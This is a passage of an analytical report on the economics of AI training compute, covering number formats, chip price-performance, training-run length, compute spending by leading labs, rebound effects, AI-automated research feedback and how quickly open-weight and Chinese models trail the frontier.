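| Original | 6×10^24 | $8.3 million | 7.2×10^17 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 6×10^24 | $5.4 million | 1.1×10^18 |
| Better method | 2×10^24 | $2.8 million | 7.2×10^17 |

Software progress, such as a better training method, lets a developer either reach the same capability with a smaller run or keep the run at 6×10^24 FLOP and train a more capable model. Data on training compute reflect the progress only in the first case.

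Estimates of training compute can also be wrong because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. An estimate from chip-hours alone, assuming 40% utilization, gives 3.8×10^24 FLOP with the H800's 16-bit peak but 7.6×10^24 with its 8-bit peak. The 8-bit peak gives the worse estimate even though DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the arithmetic, because typical utilization figures come from 16-bit runs and are too high for the 8-bit peak.

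Such mistakes are hard to avoid because developers often don't disclose which numeric format they used. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the format for only 272 of 837 notable models. FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could become standard around 2028.

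According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, lower-precision formats reduced the power needed for a given amount of training compute eightfold in ten years, while more efficient hardware reduced it twelvefold. The eightfold reduction is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 23% a year. FP8 is likely to contribute less. If it makes training 1.32 times as fast, as in Nvidia's tests, and its adoption takes four years, it will increase the number of training operations a dollar buys by about 7% a year.

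### The format behind the chip figures

Epoch AI does not use the same measure of chip performance everywhere, and the choice affects the result.

The price-performance series uses bit-operations, which are peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can do 1.979×10^15 operations per second in FP8. Multiplied by 8, that is about 1.6×10^16 bit-operations. In BF16 the chip is half as fast and the numbers have twice as many bits, so the product is the same. The series therefore doesn't include the speed a developer gains by switching from BF16 to FP8 on the same chip.

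The average performance per dollar of chips sold rose from 5.6×10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4×10^12 at the end of 2025. This average is the total bit-operations per second of all the chips sold in a quarter divided by the total paid for them, so the most widely sold chips count most.

Measuring speed in bit-operations removes the effect of number format only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. Nvidia's GB300, the Blackwell Ultra chip, is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, and the series appears to use its FP4 speed. The chip's performance per dollar in the series, multiplied by a price of about $43,000, gives roughly 6×10^16 bit-operations a second. That matches its FP4 peak of 15×10^15 four-bit operations a second, whereas its FP8 peak would give only 4×10^16 bit-operations. Because the GB300 accounted for more than half of chip spending in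 late 2025, using its FP4 speed noticeably raises the trend. Refitting the same quarterly data with its FP8 speed gives growth in performance per dollar of about 1.40-fold a year instead of 1.49-fold. For developers who train in FP8, the lower figure is probably closer to the gain they can use.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses total capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak 8-bit (FP8 or INT8) speed with that of an H100. By this measure, a GB300 counts for about 2.5 H100s, the same as the older GB200, and its extra FP4 speed is not counted. Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because it understands that the major companies now use them widely, including for training.

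The two measures give different growth rates for 2025. Based on the prices and sales in the price-performance data, the chips sold that year had 3.1 times as many bit-operations as those sold in 2024. Counting the GB300 at its FP8 speed lowers the ratio to 2.7, which matches the institute's own figure for growth in new capacity that year.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated how quickly each factor has grown in frontier models since 2018. The factors multiply, so the table compares their logarithms.

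| Source of growth | Growth per year since 2018 | Approximate share of total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The product of the three rates is about 3.6, below the measured growth of 4.2-fold, because many models lack data on at least one factor. Utilization appeared to improve about 1.1-fold a year, but the product excludes it because only 22 models had an estimate.

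Epoch AI has a newer estimate for run length alone. In 38 frontier language models released since 2020, training time grew 1.4-fold a year. The same analysis repeats the claim that longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. These figures do not fit together as a description of recent years. When compute grows fivefold and run length 1.4-fold, longer runs contribute

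ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5 = 21%

or about a fifth. To contribute a third of fivefold growth, run length would have to grow 1.7-fold a year. The third is correct only for the older data, in which run length grew 1.53-fold and total compute 4.2-fold.

More and faster chips therefore have to supply most of the growth. If run length stopped increasing while the other factors continued at their current rates, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* tested this more directly by calculating how much compute each model's chips could have supplied in exactly one year. That amount grew 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3), compared with 4.8-fold for actual training compute in the same study.

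### Why runs may stop getting longer at about nine months

A longer run performs more operations, but it also has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and release date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run that starts L years before release achieves effective compute proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

The first factor rises with run length, while the second is the penalty for starting early. The product is largest when L = 1/g.

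Epoch AI's estimate of the limit assumes that methods improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The table shows how much a developer would lose with other lengths.

| Run length | Effective compute, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 80% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
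| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

By this calculation, the best length for a training run is nine months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. A one-year run loses only 6%, so nine months is not a hard limit, though a competitor could release a better model in the meantime.

Much of the uncertainty comes from software progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for all training, the best length for a training run drops to 4.6 months. A developer that can add new chips during a run has less reason to wait for better hardware, which makes longer runs more attractive.

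The institute extrapolated the growth in run length and expected frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If that trend continued, a typical frontier run in late 2026 would last about seven months. Outside estimates for the largest recent runs are only three to four months, which suggests that run length may already have stopped growing.

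### How fast the supply of computing grows

If training runs don't get longer, growth in training compute depends more on the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, whose sales had not yet appeared in the company's reported revenue.

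Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia's by splitting its AI computing revenue between chip models and dividing each share by the model's estimated price. Disclosures by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put sales outside China up to October 2025 at 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips, compared with estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. For most estimates in the sales data, the 90% interval runs from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it.

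Sales also exceed usable capacity because buyers need time to install the chips. By the end of 2025, companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six.

The stock of installed chips can temporarily grow faster than yearly sales do. It roughly tripled in 2025 because sales had surged from a small base. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and few chips are retired, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

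The capacity of the largest AI data centre is growing faster than this. Epoch AI found that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. A company can concentrate chips in one place for a very large run even when total supply grows more slowly.

### Spending at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on computing has also risen faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

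These totals cover much more than final training runs. According to Epoch AI, research and development took only about 60% of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025, and final runs are usually a small part of research and development spending. Total spending can therefore grow while the final run stays the same size. The totals still indicate how much computing a company could devote to a large run.

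OpenAI's computing capacity has grown faster than its spending because newer chips perform more computation per dollar and per watt. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Over the same two years, its computing power rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, or roughly fourfold a year.

The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% during the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers demand from Anthropic and OpenAI a likely cause. A company that rents its chips may therefore pay more per operation even in a year when chips for sale become better value.

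### Why these rates cannot diverge for long

The 2.5-fold growth in capacity is measured in operations, while the three- to fourfold growth in company spending is measured in dollars, so the two are not directly comparable. The quarterly figures behind the price-performance trend add up to about $120 billion of AI chip purchases in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a 1.6-fold increase, so the gap is wider when both are measured in dollars. Anthropic and OpenAI can increase their spending faster than this only by taking a larger share of the market.

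They have had room to do so because the two companies together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, according to the institute's May 2026 estimate. The table starts from a 20% share and is based on the assumption that their capacity grows fourfold a year.

| End of year | Share if world capacity grows 3× a year | Share if world capacity grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
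| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 32% |
| 2027 | 36% | 51% |
| 2028 | 47% | 82% |
| 2029 | 63% | over 100% |

In practice, growth in the two companies' capacity would slow well before they reached 100%, because Google, Meta and many others also need chips. It would then have to fall towards the world rate, unless chip production accelerated.

A developer can make its largest training run grow faster than its total computing capacity only by giving that run a growing share of its chips. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so that share could rise, but this would leave fewer chips for experiments and users.

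Producing AI computing capacity faster would require much more money. If price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, the industry's spending on AI chips and data centres would have to grow 2.7-fold a year for new capacity to grow fourfold a year. Starting from a hypothetical $1 trillion in 2027, close to 1% of the world's current economic output, spending would reach about $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. If spending instead keeps growing about 1.7-fold a year, as it recently has at the largest cloud companies, new capacity will continue to grow about 2.5-fold a year.

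## Whether savings cut spending or buy larger models

A developer that learns to train more cheaply can keep the money or train a larger model. The choice depends on what determines the size of its training runs.

### Three cases

Suppose the cost of a unit of effective compute falls by a factor of s, either because each operation costs less or because fewer are needed. A developer with a fixed target, such as matching an existing open model, still needs the same amount of effective compute, so its spending also falls by a factor of s.

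A developer with a fixed budget gets s times as much effective compute. Large developers' budgets are often fixed in the short run because they have already bought their chips or signed long contracts for them, so a faster run frees chip time but doesn't lower their costs much.

A developer that chooses its budget for profit has to weigh the cost of a larger run against its value. Let B be the budget in dollars, and measure compute in units that cost one dollar before the saving, so that the budget now buys sB units. If value grows as a power of compute,

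profit = A(sB)^β − B

where A is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1, so that doubling compute less than doubles the value. The developer should add money until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value:

βA · s^β · B^(β−1) = 1

Solving for B gives the best budget:

B = (βA)^(1/(1−β)) · s^(β/(1−β))

The exponent on s is positive, so cheaper compute raises spending. At the old budget, the saving multiplies the value of the last dollar by s^β, so spending more becomes worthwhile. The amount of compute, sB, grows even faster than spending, in proportion to s^(1/(1−β)).

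The result changes if value grows with the logarithm of compute. Profit is then A·ln(sB) − B, and the last dollar spent adds A/B in value regardless of s. The best budget is therefore A both before and after the saving, so the developer spends the same amount and gets s times as much compute.

If value levels off faster than a logarithm, the best budget falls as training becomes more efficient. The reduction in pretraining loss levels off this way, so if a model's value were proportional to that reduction, the same derivation would apply with β = −α, where α is the exponent in the scaling law. But a small fall in loss can enable a model to do a job it previously failed at, so value may grow much faster than loss falls.

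The table shows these cases for the illustrative run, with the 1.54-fold saving from 8-bit arithmetic and α = 0.15. In the profit rows, $8.3 million is the best budget before the saving.

| What sets the budget | Spending | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the saving | $8.3 million | 6.0×10^24 |
| Fixed target | $5.4 million | 6.0×10^24 |
| Profit, value proportional to the fall in loss | $7.9 million | 8.7×10^24 |
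| Fixed budget, or profit with logarithmic value | $8.3 million | 9.2×10^24 |
| Profit, β = 0.2 | $9.3 million | 1.03×10^25 |
| Profit, β = 0.5 | $12.8 million | 1.42×10^25 |

There is little direct evidence on how value grows with compute, but past trends suggest a rough ceiling for β. The price of an operation has fallen about 1.43-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the operations needed 2.7-fold a year. Together, these trends make effective compute about 3.9 times cheaper each year. If this alone had caused the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs, β would be about 0.48. If better methods instead reduced the operations needed 10-fold a year, β would be about 0.32. β is probably lower than these figures because investors' expectations and companies' revenue also pushed budgets up.

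### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper to use, people tend to use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. The Jevons paradox is the extreme case, in which greater efficiency increases total use of a resource. Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* (2025) gives the original example, which the English economist William Stanley Jevons described in 1865. James Watt's steam engine burned much less coal than earlier engines, but so many industries adopted it that demand for coal rose. According to Michigan Public (2025), economists largely forgot the idea until the 1970s, when governments began to require more efficient cars.

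Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied the Jevons paradox to AI in January 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap models had raised doubts about demand for chips. Northeastern Global News (2025) reported that economists disagreed about whether it fits.

The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* explains that the Jevons paradox requires demand to respond strongly to price. If the price of effective compute falls by a factor of s and developers buy s^ε times as much, spending changes by a factor of s^(ε−1), where ε is the price elasticity of demand. This elasticity is 0 with a fixed target and 1 with a fixed budget. In the profit case it is 1/(1−β), so spending rises whenever β is positive.

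The effect of a saving on training compute also depends on its type. A better method reduces the operations needed for a given result, so total operations rise only if ε is above 1. INT8 training makes each operation cheaper without reducing the number needed, so any rebound increases training compute, even if spending falls. Growth in training compute is therefore weak evidence that savings have raised spending.

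Epoch AI warns against relying on the energy analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that the rebound is too small to increase total use. Better fuel economy in cars, for example, has mostly reduced costs. More efficient water use, however, has often increased consumption.

Epoch AI's argument for higher AI spending is based on how a new method affects the largest training runs. A method with a "performance effect" makes a run of a given size produce a better model. This raises the return on a larger budget, which gives leading developers a reason to train larger models. An "access effect" lets more developers reach an existing level of capability. Epoch AI expects the main design changes in DeepSeek-V3 to improve very large runs, whereas distillation mostly widens access.

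The history of computing suggests that such a rebound can end. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers as a share of the US economy rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash, possibly because most buyers already had the machines they needed. The market for chatbots could saturate in the same way. But Epoch AI expects spending to keep rising if AI can do a large part of human work, because companies could then pay for computing with money that now goes to wages.

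### What one saving is worth in months

A one-time saving can also be expressed as a number of months of normal growth. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g^(t/12) in t months. Setting this equal to s and solving for t gives

months = 12 · ln(s) / ln(g)

For the 1.54-fold saving and fivefold yearly growth in compute, this is 12 × 0.432 / 1.609, or about 3.2 months.

| Saving | Size | Months of 5× compute growth | Months of 3.5× cost growth |
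|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's measured FP8 speedup | 1.32× | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 8-bit arithmetic in the example run | 1.54× | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| A method with a compute multiplier of 3 | 3× | 8.2 | 10.5 |

With a fixed budget, the developer can train the larger model about three months ahead of the compute trend. If its runs stay on the trend instead, the cost of each run returns to its old level after about four months.

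Switching to a lower-precision number format reduces training costs once but doesn't change how fast they grow. If the example run's cost grows 3.5-fold a year, it reaches about $102 million after two years, or $66 million if the run uses 8-bit arithmetic from the start. The first cost stays 1.54 times the second because both grow at the same rate.

A steady fall in price requires repeated savings. For number formats alone to deliver the 1.43-fold yearly fall in the price of an operation, developers would need a new 1.54-fold saving roughly every 14 months. A 16-bit format can be halved only four times, to 1 bit. Even if each halving saved 1.54-fold, which is optimistic, the four together would offset only about 13 months of growth in compute. New chips and better methods are not as close to a limit.

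### Spending since 2024

The leading companies' spending has risen, though it would have fallen if they had used efficiency gains only to reach fixed targets. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's total computing bill has grown about fourfold a year.

These increases rule out the fixed-target case for the companies as a whole, but they don't show that efficiency caused the growth. Revenue, competition and investors' expectations were also rising, and spending might have grown at least as fast without the savings. A stronger test would compare similar developers with access to different methods. No one has published such a comparison, partly because useful methods spread quickly.

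The AI company Magic is a clearer example of a developer using savings to fund a larger run. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. At the same price per operation, a run using as much compute as DeepSeek's would have cost about $25 million. Magic then scaled its run up tenfold, for about $4 million, and surpassed every publicly available open base model on its perplexity tests. The larger run cost eight times as much as the earlier one, but much less than it would have with older methods.

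### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 shows how a final training run can shrink while a company's total spending grows. Earlier generations of GPT each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5's pretraining would have taken about 10^27 FLOP on that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier.

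Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Combining the low figures gives 86 million chip-hours, and the high ones give 396 million.

The saving came from reinforcement learning. Before September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. New techniques for training reasoning models then made the later stage far more productive. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with round numbers:

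| | Pretraining | Later training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older approach | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| With reasoning training, similar performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The tenfold reduction in pretraining is a rough estimate that varies between tests.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because reinforcement learning on a larger model needs more experiments and more specially prepared training problems, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. So the smaller run doesn't show that OpenAI had reached a target and wanted to save money. A deadline can limit a training run as much as a budget can, and none of the three cases includes one.

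The savings on the final run did not reduce OpenAI's research budget, which nearly doubled that year. Some of the computing went to experiments on the new techniques. More recently, developers have used more of it to run AI models that write research code. OpenAI said in July 2026 that internal coding's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so internal coding may not have become the largest use.

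Reasoning training could cut the cost of the final run only while reasoning training itself used little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, the $2 million in the example becomes $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight, which brings the total above the original $202 million. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this, but the sharp fall in its pretraining loss during 2026 is consistent with a return to larger runs.

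### Models that help make training cheaper

Savings could arrive faster if AI does more of the research that produces them. Researchers use a model to find cheaper ways to train, put the savings into a better model, and use that model to find more savings. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped its engineers cut the cost of serving users by 20%.

Whether this feedback makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Researchers measure this with a parameter, r, where doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If AI did all the research, and each gain in efficiency allowed proportionally more of it, progress would accelerate as long as r stayed above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, based on limited data.

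AI does only part of the research now, so the present feedback is weaker. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated its strength by multiplying three numbers:

- The return to research, which they set at 1 because efficiency and research effort had both grown about threefold a year.
- The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
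- The points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is roughly 6.5.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1, so one more point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

The available evidence suggests that each additional point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no clear effect on their productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain from AI. Spread evenly over 16 points, that gain is a factor of 4^(1/16), or 1.09, per point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, but they also expect the return per point to be rising.

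Their conclusion depends heavily on the rate of software progress. Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If it does, and research effort still grows threefold, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

METR examined the feedback inside Anthropic and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers that AI labour has already about doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power.

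AI agents may also run out of easy savings quickly. When METR let them work on the NanoGPT speedrun, they found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers' returns diminished much more slowly.

### Why compute could still be a bottleneck

Adding researchers, human or artificial, may achieve little without more compute for their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company increases compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is below 1, the amount of compute limits research effort, however much labour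 is added.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from their two models. When they counted all research compute equally, σ was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. When they counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier run a company could afford, σ was −0.10, or effectively zero. Compute had become cheaper relative to wages, but each near-frontier experiment had become more expensive because frontier runs kept growing. The data are not enough to determine which model is right, especially since Whitfill and Wu had to assume the same ratio of research to training compute for every company and year.

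Gains that appear only at scale create a separate bottleneck in the training run itself. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until training compute increases. If much past progress came from methods limited by compute in this way, studies that attribute all of that progress to research have overestimated r. Ho, in the Epoch AI essay on software progress, considers this a strong reason to doubt a runaway acceleration, though he still sees about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year.

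Developers may have found scale-dependent methods mainly because they were looking for them. A company that expects its next run to be larger has little reason to study methods that work best at a fixed size. If compute were fixed, researchers could look for different improvements, and Ho thinks some might come from better training data.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, offers another reply in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). He argues that the error is small if companies measure progress over short periods. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3×10^25 in 2026:

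| Size at which the company tests its 2026 methods | Compute the 2025 methods would need to match them | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3× |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.5×10^25 FLOP | 2.5× |

The second row excludes the benefit of the larger run. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is about a quarter smaller, and so is the estimate of r.

The correction could be larger with real methods. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as C^0.388, so tripling the compute raises it 1.53-fold. If all of a year's improvements depended on scale that strongly, the 3.3-fold gain would shrink to about 2.2-fold, and the estimate of r would fall by about a third. That would leave an r of 1.9 above 1 but push an r of 1.2 below it.

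Neither calculation includes methods that researchers can discover only with larger runs. If such methods matter, AI-assisted research and training compute are complements, so a company that finds savings faster also has more reason to pay for larger runs.

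## Who can afford to train a frontier model

Cheaper training lets small developers match older models, but also lets the largest developers train better new ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. It predicts that each capability will spread to more developers while the biggest spenders stay ahead.

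### The access and performance effects

In their model, money buys operations, and operations produce performance. A developer that spends i dollars on training reaches performance

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and depends on chip prices, and f_a converts operations into performance and depends on training methods. Both improve over time. A given performance then costs less, which is the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which is the performance effect. In one of the paper's examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

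Suppose a new capability appears once performance passes some level. As efficiency improves, a large company reaches that level first, a mid-sized company later and an individual last. By the time the individual gets there, the large company has moved well beyond it.

If a leader spends ten times as much as a rival and both use the same chips and methods, any improvement multiplies their effective compute by the same factor. The tenfold ratio stays the same, but the gap in loss shrinks. Under the scaling law used earlier, with α = 0.15, if the leader's removable loss is 0.40, the rival's is 0.565. An 89-fold gain in efficiency lowers these figures to 0.204 and 0.288, which halves the gap. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on how a small difference in loss affects what a model can do.

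Pilz and colleagues recognise that their argument is limited by the performance ceiling on some tasks. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget adds almost nothing and other developers can catch up. A leader may still keep its customers if switching is costly or if its size lowers its costs. In direct contests, such as trading or litigation, even a slightly better model may capture most of the reward.

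The basic model also rests on three simplifying assumptions, which the paper relaxes in turn:

- Each developer's spending stays constant. In practice, the largest developers have increased theirs fastest, which widens their lead.
- Everyone benefits equally from better methods and chips. But leading companies now publish much less about their methods, and some design their own chips, which also widens the lead.
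- Developers can use only models they have trained themselves. In fact, they can pay for access to a better model, download one whose developer has released its weights, or steal one. All three spread capabilities faster than falling training costs would.

### A $100 million run three years later

The model itself contains no rates of progress, but the estimates from earlier sections can supply them. Suppose a frontier run costs $100 million today. If the cost of frontier runs keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, a frontier run in three years will cost

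$100 million × 3.5³ ≈ $4.3 billion

If chips become 1.49 times cheaper each year and better methods cut the compute needed threefold, matching today's model in three years will cost

$100 million ÷ (1.49 × 3)³ ≈ $1.1 million

The second result depends heavily on the rate of software progress. The last column below gives the lag of a developer that always spends a tenth as much as the leader but has the same chips and methods. The lag in months is 12·ln(10)/ln(G), where G is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute, which equals 3.5 × 1.49 × the rate of software progress.

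| Software progress per year | Cost of matching today's model in three years | Time until $1 million is enough to match it | Lag with a tenth of the leader's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | $3.8 million | 4.2 years | 12 months |
| 3× | $1.1 million | 3.1 years | 10 months |
| 10× | $30,000 | 1.7 years | 7 months |

Faster progress in training efficiency shortens the time a follower needs to catch up with the leader, even if the leader continues to spend ten times as much. A follower only a few months behind may therefore still have far less computing power than the leader.

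The matching costs cover only the final run. If research computing costs 4 to 10 times as much as final runs, as it did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, a $1.1 million run implies a total computing cost of $4.5 million to $11 million. A follower might need fewer experiments because others have already shown what works. The table also applies the same yearly saving at every scale, although some methods help large runs more.

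### How many developers train at the largest scales

About a dozen developers had trained very large models by mid-2025. Epoch AI identified 33 models that it estimated had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Seven of the 12 developers are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) and three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai). The other two are Mistral of France and Aramco of Saudi Arabia. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million at the illustrative run's prices.

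Only two developers on the list, Anthropic and xAI, had a model with a numerical estimate above 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's estimate was speculative. OpenAI and Google may have passed 10^26 too, since the list gives no figure for several of their models. The institute also could not rule out that 22 more models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It estimated many of the figures from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against models with known compute.

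Total computing capacity is a better guide to who could pay for the next generation of models. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of that capacity for five leading developers at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The estimates include computing used for research and for serving users. SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
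| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together, the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30% of the AI computing power that chip companies had sold by then. Ownership is more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, so a developer can reach the frontier without owning data centres if it can raise enough money to rent them.

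### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have stayed within a year of the leaders. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found that they lagged by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its earlier analysis, listed in *Open-weight models*, had put the lag at about three months in October 2025.

Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on tests whose questions are not public. A likely reason is that developers tune their models for well-known tests or train on text that contains the answers. Two of the nine tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 were private. For hacking skills, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four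 to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Models compared with the leaders | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, general capability, 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Open-weight, public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight, private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
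| Open-weight, hacking skills, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese, general capability, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4, nine tests | CAISI | about 8 months |

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is the best evidence for a smaller gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. But it did much worse on security tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It also never gained full control of the target in 41 tests of software exploits, while those US models did so in 20 on average. A single ranking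 is therefore weak evidence that a follower has caught up overall.

Estimates of training compute give more direct evidence of the access effect. The scores below are from Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150 |
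| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with about one-eleventh of the compute. Training Kimi K2.5 would have cost around $8 million at the illustrative run's prices.

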